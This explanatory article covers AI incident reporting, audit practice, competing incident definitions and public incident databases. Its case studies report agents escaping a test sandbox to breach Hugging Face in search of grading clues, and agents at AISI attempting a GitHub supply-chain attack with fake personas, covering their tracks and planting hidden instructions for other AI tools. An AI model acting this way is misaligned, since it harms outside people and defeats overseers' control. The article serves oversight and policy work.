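# Incident reporting and post-incident audits for AI systems, and why near misses go unreviewed

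## What happens after an AI system fails

Incident reporting is the practice of recording a system's failures and telling the people who need to know. A post-incident audit is a later review of what happened, why, and whether the repair works. Aviation has done both for decades. AI developers and regulators are still deciding who should report what to whom, and they use "incident" in several senses. A useful broad definition is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit someone had set on it.

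One such event, in July 2026, triggered almost every part of this process. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents (programs that can take actions as well as write text) running on those models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 workers in the production system that serves datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. By then the company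 knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Agents, harnesses, transcripts and test environments

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness gives it instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output (such as running a command or opening a web page) and feeds back the results. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that hands out test tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

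After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that the agents had been trying to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The figure is the company's own and comes from a test designed with hindsight. If it is even roughly right, knowing which model was involved tells an investigator little about the cause of a failure without knowing the harness it ran in.

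The transcript of an agent's run records the agent's inputs, its written reasoning, its messages and every call it made to a tool. It is the closest thing an investigator has to a flight recorder, but what the agent writes can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the booking exists only if the airline's database holds a reservation. Transcripts can also be too long and numerous for investigators to read in full. METR worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

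A test environment, or sandbox, is an isolated virtual computer meant to keep an agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes vary in how isolated they are. Some tasks require internet access or installing software, so developers leave certain openings and try to control them. During a test, developers may also switch off some of the protections that customers get. OpenAI did this in July to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to.

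### From the first alert to the lesson

The first step is detection, whether by monitoring software, the developer's staff, users, or an affected outside party. Hugging Face got its alert from a system in which a language model sorts security logs and picks out related signals. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the compromise had ended, and concerned different activity. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were by then attacking the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI writes that nothing linked this activity to Hugging Face at the time. Two days before the alert, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or not acted on earlier warning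 signs.

Incident response means stopping the damage and restoring service. The affected organisation's security, technical and legal staff do most of it, often with hired specialists. They contain the system and, if they are careful, preserve evidence. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Another copy turned up later, and they shut it down on 29 July.

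The preserved evidence connected the two cases. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. Until then, each company had known only part of what had happened.

Reporting means telling people outside the response team that an incident has happened. The operator of the affected system usually writes the report for an authority, the people harmed or the public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI first informed Hugging Face and the maker of the software whose flaws the agents had exploited, and then told the public.

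Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and look for causes. Hugging Face began investigating while its response was still under way, running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle the material because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI ran its own investigation, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour separately. The Decoder reported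 that METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it.

The owner of the failed system is responsible for corrective action, which changes the system or the rules for running it. Some of OpenAI's changes are technical, such as tighter isolation for test workloads. Others are procedural. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also committed to clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether these measures work, because METR's terms of reference excluded the planned remedies. The published assurance therefore relies on OpenAI's account and on oversight by its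 own governance bodies, including a committee of its foundation's board.

The last step is to share the lessons with others who run similar systems. Companies do this through technical reports, conference talks (OpenAI gave one at Black Hat, a security conference) and closed channels between firms. When this goes well, other developers get a warning specific enough to act on before they have the same failure.

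### Sharing, reporting and responding

Policy discussions often conflate three of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose information-sharing pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish them in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The comparison below follows that brief.

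| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
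| Who | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing, reporting and response are worth distinguishing in practice because each can interfere with another. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will tell their peers about fewer worrying test results if doing so triggers a legal duty to report them. Reporting needs a clear threshold. If the threshold is vague, companies report different things and the authority receives more paperwork than it can handle. Response takes people and preparation, which a duty to report does not supply, so an agency can receive a good notice and have nobody able to act on it.

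The Frontier Model Forum therefore concludes that near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, should generally be shared voluntarily rather than reported under a legal requirement. The argument has merit, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file mandatory reports, so they benefit from narrow requirements. The case for voluntary sharing depends largely on whether companies share what no law makes them report, and there is little evidence that they do. The members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum writes that the first year led to concrete safety improvements but does not describe any, so outsiders cannot judge how much companies share, or whether they would disclose a failure that embarrassed them.

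### A report and an audit

A report gives notice that something happened, while an audit determines why, which takes longer. The Forum warns about deadlines because if a rule requires a report within days and also expects it to include the root cause, the people filing it will have to guess at the cause.

The July disclosures show how much the first account of an incident can differ from later ones. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The first statement also said the agents were after the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, METR reported that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate. According to METR, they wrongly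 believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained each answer by the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. OpenAI's account still gives the search for solutions as a primary reason for the attack, though it also describes agents that kept going for days after they had the answer.

The July notice was still useful to defenders elsewhere, and it went out the day after OpenAI made the connection. But the right remedy depends on why the agents acted as they did. If they were simply seeking answers, hiding the answers better would help a lot. OpenAI found only after the 21 July notice that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. That points instead to removing broken tasks and training agents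 to stop and say so when a task looks impossible.

Response and audit can also conflict. Responders want the compromised machine wiped and running again, while an investigator wants it left as it was. Responders can finish their job by restoring service and removing the intruder without anyone learning why the failure occurred. A full audit would cover the events, their causes and whether the fix was adequate. METR's work was a partial audit because it covered the agents' behaviour over about a week, but not OpenAI's response or remedies. OpenAI's report covers more, but the company was writing about itself.

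### Two institutions from aviation

Proposals for AI borrow heavily from aviation, mostly from two American bodies with different jobs. The first is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove details that would identify the sender, warn the industry about urgent hazards and put the reports into a public, searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise pilots, pays for the system but does not run it, and that separation is a large part of why people send reports. The system collects accounts of events that would otherwise go unreported, but it does not investigate accidents or rule on their causes.

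The second is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and major accidents in other forms of transport. Congress set it up in 1967 and later separated it entirely from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises airlines. Its investigators get technical help from the airline and the manufacturer, which know the aircraft best, but the board alone determines the probable cause. It then publishes its findings and recommends changes. Because it cannot write rules or impose fines, its influence depends on the quality of its investigations and on how awkward it is to ignore its recommendations publicly.

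## Incident, near miss and hazard: where the definitions draw the line

Aviation can divide the work between two bodies partly because it has settled its vocabulary. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is a lesser event that affected safety or could have. AI has no such agreement. Aviation's definitions are clear, but computer scientists and philosophers have long debated what artificial intelligence is, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. If an agent tries to plant malicious code and a human stops it, the event may be an incident, a hazard or a near miss, depending on the definition.

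### Definitions based on harm

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops policy standards, published its definitions in 2024 after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, according to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

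- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same as that of an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda place near misses under hazards, so in OECD usage a near miss is not an incident. Their notes also count psychological harm, financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so the bar for harm is lower than the list suggests.

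The AI Incident Database has a wider definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without judging whether the claims are true. To decide whether an event implicates the system, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

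A chain of events counts as "near harm" only if it could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system stopped it. This covers a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because in that case a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The rule keeps the database from filling up with blocked requests, but it also means the database will usually have no incident record of a safeguard that only just held.

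The AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of workshop slides, explains why the database uses the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" excluded intentional harm, while "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" did not describe events. Because the database required an event, submissions that did not meet its criteria had built up in the review queue by 2022. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) classified these submissions as "issues", which are roughly OECD hazards without the near misses.

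AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI and algorithmic controversies, also accepts potential harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also be a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" that causes or could cause harm. Requiring publicity is reasonable for a repository that depends on public sources, but it would be a poor condition in a general definition because it would exclude failures that companies kept quiet. "Sudden" is awkward too, because a biased hiring tool can reject people for years without any sudden event.

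Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange similar terms as stages. A hazard is a condition of the system that becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and an incident can follow from that situation. Incidents include both harm events, which cause harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition for research and do not claim it is ready for use in a rule.

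Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels. The OECD wants near misses recorded as much as Wei and Heim do, but under another name. The label matters when a duty depends on it. Sidhu and colleagues note, for instance, that the EU AI Act's reporting duty applies mainly once harm has occurred. Waiting for harm is also a practical problem, because a developer may quickly discover that somebody has stolen a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) but never learn what the thief did with them.

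### A definition based on control

On 16 October 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and national standards institute (NIST) published a definition that does not depend on harm. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence.

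Under their definition, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more such agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" the operator put in place to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. This applies whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the organisation. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

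The definitions differ on whether a breach of limits that harms nobody is an incident. Under the OECD's definition it is not, because harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database counts such a breach only if it nearly caused harm, while the US agencies count it if it is significant.

The meaning of "near miss" depends on what the event narrowly missed. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox and looks around a live network, but staff shut it down before it does any damage. This is a near miss if the standard is harm, but a failure if the standard is control. A control near miss comes earlier, for example when an agent finds an open route out of its sandbox and a monitor stops the run before the agent takes it. If a company announces "a near miss" without saying which kind it means, readers can't tell whether it lost control of the agent.

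The weak point in the US definition is the word "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until that work is done, two developers can apply the definition in good faith and count different events.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July runs

A July 2026 case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much these definitions differ. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks used for hacking exercises. Staff tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

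In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public opened suspect code, but in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

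AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. It also writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

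For this test, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed the task had no solution within its scope. This only partly explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or real targets, and it remains unsure when they understood that they were acting on real people. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, rightly warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for commercial products. The account is also AISI's own, and when AISI published it,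 the scope of an independent review by METR was still under discussion.

The table applies each definition to the July runs.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does a breach count without harm? | The July runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Yes | No, but it can be a hazard | Hazard, if AISI is right that no harm resulted |
| AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | No | Only if harm was close | Incident, because an outsider stopped the code |
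| AIAAIC | No | Only if it could cause harm and becomes public | Probably an incident, once AISI had published |
| Wei and Heim | No | Only if it could have caused harm | Incident, as a near miss |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Yes, if significant and uninstructed | Control incident |

The OECD row is less certain than it looks. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards. The machine-written explanation in its entry on this event, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), counts the attempt to introduce malicious code as a harm in itself, and the fake personas as a further harm to the software community. This reading has some support, because the OECD's list includes harm to communities and a maintainer had to deal with a fraud. But if every attempt counts as a harm, the definitions no longer separate incidents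 from hazards. The entry also says a British government laboratory developed the AI, when AISI was testing models that companies had developed, so its reasoning deserves limited weight.

The US result depends on the word "implicit", which makes the agencies' wording cover limits that the operator plainly intended but did not state. This matters because AISI had permitted internet access and had not forbidden deception, so the agents arguably broke no stated rule. The faulty prompts do not change the result, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

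If a network filter at AISI had instead blocked the agent's connection to GitHub, the event would probably not have counted as an incident in the AI Incident Database, because a built-in safeguard would have contained it. It could still have been a control near-miss under the US definitions. Until the block, the agent would have behaved as it actually did.

### Actions that an attacker caused

The US definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, which excludes a large group of events. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agencies class actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately built backdoor in the model as instructed, and they do not treat either as the primary cause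 of a control incident.

The exclusion fits the agencies' distinction between cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, and control incidents, which originate in the AI system. US law already defines cybersecurity incidents, and security teams know to respond to an intruder by finding the way in, closing it and replacing the stolen credentials. Those steps are not enough when the agent found the route itself, because the cause may lie in its training or in the task. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Counting the two kinds of incident separately also makes the statistics easier to interpret, because a combined total would not show whether agents had become worse at respecting limits or attackers had become better at fooling them.

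The objection is that the exclusion leaves out much of what can go wrong once agents are in ordinary use. A deployed agent may spend much of its time reading text written by strangers. If a sentence hidden in an invoice causes it to pay out money, the customer has lost the money and the operator's controls have failed, but the exclusion means this is not a control incident. The AI Incident Database would include the case. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into transferring control of an account.

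The gap is fairly small for the agencies' main audience, developers, who choose much of what an agent reads in training and testing. But the agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, and Green expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If an insurer used the definition for customer-service agents, the same gap would apply to them.

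The boundary is also hard to apply. In the July runs, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. No human attacker took part. The later agents' actions fall outside the definition, as instructed actions, only if the first agent counts as an "adversarial source", and it is unclear from the wording whether it does. The first agent also planted hidden instructions for outside AI tools to find. If one of those tools had obeyed, a single chain of events would have contained an uninstructed action followed by an instructed one.

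The distinction therefore works better as a finding at the end of an investigation than as a filter at the start. Staff who see an agent misbehave will often not know whether anyone directed it. If they must decide that before filing a report, some events will go to the security team, some to the safety team and some to neither.

### One incident or many

In the July episode, agents built on two models took 19 actions across 10 runs of one evaluation. AISI considers that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page likewise lists the whole episode as one record, number 1633, with four source reports attached.

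The rate of affected runs looks different when it is broken down by model. Overall, 10 of the 122 runs were affected, about 8%. By subtraction, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, or about 21% of its 43 runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was one in 35, about 3%, and for the other five models it was none in 44. These percentages treat the runs as independent, but some agents reused what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so one failure may have made the next more likely.

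Atherton and McGregor have the most detailed rules for such cases. A new article about a known event is added to the existing record as another report. A separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms is a "variant". A coordinated campaign can be one incident, and an event within it can also have its own record if its date, victim or consequences make that useful. The attempt on the open-source project could arguably qualify. But editors should not create records merely to log every post or target. These rules are sensible for a searchable archive, but they make the number of records a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because that number depends on what editors judge useful to find.

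The OECD's phrase "series of events" lets one incident cover many occurrences. Perset and Aranda explain that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but they do not say when a series should be split. The OECD's monitor can split one by accident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The entry on the GitHub attack is dated 20 August, 16 days after AISI's disclosure. A story that returns to the news can therefore raise the count without any new failure.

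The US definition refers to "one or more" agents, so the roughly 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face can belong to one control incident. It is less clear where that incident ends, because days later OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which could reasonably count as part of the same incident or as a separate one.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures, and harm spread over many people or deployments, among the field's open problems. This is harder for AI than for most technologies because so many users share one model. If a faulty update led an assistant to delete files belonging to 10,000 customers, counting one incident would understate the damage, but counting 10,000 would obscure the fact that a single repair would stop the deletions. Companies could also lower their totals by counting many events as one incident, and those that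 searched their logs most carefully would look the worst because they would report more incidents.

A record can avoid much of this by having one entry for the common cause that separately lists the number of occurrences, the agents and people involved, and the number of runs in which the failure could have happened. AISI published most of those figures for July, and outsiders could not have recounted its 19 actions without them.

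## Public incident databases and what they can record

Few AI failures are described publicly in as much detail as AISI published about its July runs. For most, the only public record is a news story. Several organisations collect these stories so that others can search and count them, and much of what people say about trends in AI failures is based on these collections.

### From news story to record

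The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, set it up, and a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a published report, which an editor checks against the database's definition of an incident and files under a new or existing record. Editors also annotate the reports by hand and search for events that nobody has submitted. The numbering of records had reached 1618 in the batch for May to July 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The number of reports had already passed 5,000 in January, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026).

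The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software for nearly all of this work. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD describes the steps that follow:

1. The software retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, using only a summary of each event.
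3. The models then label the individual articles. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes theirs.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, drawing on the top three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.

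The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws its entries from articles whose claims the OECD does not independently verify. On 2 December 2026 it held about 19,565 entries, up from about 17,048 when its newest entry dated from 16 September, or roughly 33 more a day. At this pace the monitor adds about as many entries in two weeks as the AI Incident Database added in the year to July 2026, so neither database's total is a count of AI failures in any ordinary sense.

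The automated grouping also makes mistakes. One entry that the OECD dated 1 December combines a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain with real attacks on Canadian government systems. Another entry with the same date covers the Canadian attacks again. The machine-written explanation for the combined entry treats the breach of the simulated network as actual harm.

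Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in 2019. It takes public submissions, and volunteers help maintain it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and classify each incident, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker gathers no reports of its own, so it covers only incidents in that database and has the same gaps.

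The same lists often include two collections of a different kind, AVID and ATLAS. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues weaknesses in AI models and systems, and a non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains it. ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. Both collections can include a weakness or an attack method before it has hurt anyone, so they are useful for defending a system but not for learning how often systems fail.

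### Sorting by cause and by harm

Some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by the harm that followed. Sidhu and colleagues describe two of each. One of the causal schemes, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, records what a system was for, what technique it used and what technical fault caused the failure. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". The other, MIT's causal taxonomy, is coarser and records only who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and at what stage of the system's life it arose.

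A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven broad categories, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

The AI Incident Database's record 1544 shows why causes are harder to classify. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a waterway. From news stories, an editor can classify the harm and tell that the car was in service and that nobody intended the outcome. But to name the technical fault, the editor would need to know whether the car failed to detect the water, misjudged its depth or relied on a bad map, and news stories seldom establish that.

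The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people can classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this variety, arguing that the schemes are used to answer different questions and, unlike conflicting legal definitions, do not have to be reconciled. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Schemes that classify incidents by AI technique also become outdated. One designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

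### MIT's test of language models as classifiers

MIT's tracker uses a model to classify everything because human labour is short, so its value depends on how well the model classifies. In the June 2026 pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on 10 incidents. They classified each incident by severity (rated separately for 10 types of harm), risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, domain and subdomain. They then settled their disagreements, and MIT compared eight models' answers with the agreed labels.

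MIT counted exact matches for categories with no natural order. For severity and EU risk level, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two ratings, so a three-grade disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-grade disagreement. Before they conferred, the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 on severity, which MIT classes as only "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level.

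With the tracker's original instructions, several models matched or beat this human baseline on severity, domain and cause. On subdomain, the models that fell short missed the baseline by about one incident. On EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every scheme.

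MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline and that the approach is viable, but the evidence is weak. The clarifications were a response to errors on the same 10 incidents that MIT then used to score them, so the final result may not carry over to new cases. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for checking. The comparison probably also favors the models, because each model's score measures its agreement with a settled consensus, while the human baseline measures agreement between two people's first judgements and so includes both people's errors.

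The low human agreement on severity may matter more than anything the test found about models. If two experts can read the same reports and agree this little, charts that show severity getting worse deserve caution, whether people or models did the rating. The good scores on cause are also less impressive than they sound, because MIT's causal categories leave out why the system failed.

### What the press does not see

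Apart from AVID and ATLAS, all these collections depend largely on someone making an event public, which keeps out most near misses. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that existing databases do not track near misses. That is too strong for the AI Incident Database, whose definition includes near harm, but it is close to accurate in practice. The near misses that are recorded tend to be visible from outside, such as when a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic (record 1539). If a monitor stops an agent inside a company's test environment, there may be no outside witness. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

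Near misses belong in the OECD's hazard category, but the category is filling up with other material. Of the first 17 entries listed for 1 December, six were hazards. They covered a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices, warnings from a Danish and a British financial authority, a credit-rating agency's stress test, the Bangladesh Army's warning about fake content, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. None describes a particular AI system that nearly caused harm. This is a small sample, but anyone who used the monitor's hazard count to measure near misses would be counting a good deal of speculation.

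Events inside companies occasionally reach the public record. In incident 1471 in the AI Incident Database, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. But Atherton placed only 11 of the 148 records added between May and July under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation. Part of the difference probably comes from who notices the incident. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice has good reason to tell the police and perhaps a reporter, while the staff who see an agent misuse its access often work for the company responsible for the agent.

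News values also affect which incidents get recorded. A student analysis of AI incident journalism for the AI Incident Database points to political bias, conflicts of interest and editors' judgements about what readers want. Even when an event is well covered, its database entry usually doesn't give the cause. Most titles in the May–July batch contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", which is honest editing but also shows how little anyone has established. METR needed the agents' transcripts, which no newspaper had, to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

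In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared, instead of press reports. They were looking for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and chose this source because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that does not occur in ordinary use. Shared transcripts can reveal failures that no journalist covered and show the agent's own words. But a user has to notice something odd and choose to share it, so an agent that hides its behaviour well will rarely appear.

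### A year of new records

The public databases are most often quoted for their growth. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, reported that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. This growth in reports does not establish that AI is becoming more dangerous at about the same rate.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 records (1153 to 1253) for August to October 2025. Atherton's February, May and August 2026 editions added 108, 109 and 148. The total for the year from August 2025 to July 2026 was 466 records, with 47% more in the last quarter than in the first.

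However, many of the events recorded in that last quarter were old. Only about 40 of the first 122 records in the batch have dates between May and July 2026. Others, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021 and an earthquake warning that failed in 2023, were added in 2026 because that was when an editor got to them.

Where the editors chose to look also changed the total. Fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 he grouped under political and civic influence. Without those 15, the increase over the previous quarter falls from 36% to 22%. This comparison is still imperfect, because he was already running similar searches of Balkan news in the earlier quarter. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

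Sorting the records by the date of the event would solve the first problem but not the second. It would also create a new one, since recent periods always appear to have fewer incidents until editors catch up. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the database's yearly totals, notes that the figures for past years keep changing.

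The remaining difficulty is the lack of a denominator. The number of records is roughly the product of three quantities:

records = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that someone records

The database measures only the number of records, so a 47% rise could reflect very different changes in AI use, failures per use, and the share of failures recorded. If people used AI twice as much and the recorded share stayed the same, failures per use fell by about 27%. If use stayed flat and editors recorded a 50% larger share of failures, failures per use fell slightly. Failures per use could also have risen sharply while companies became better at concealing them.

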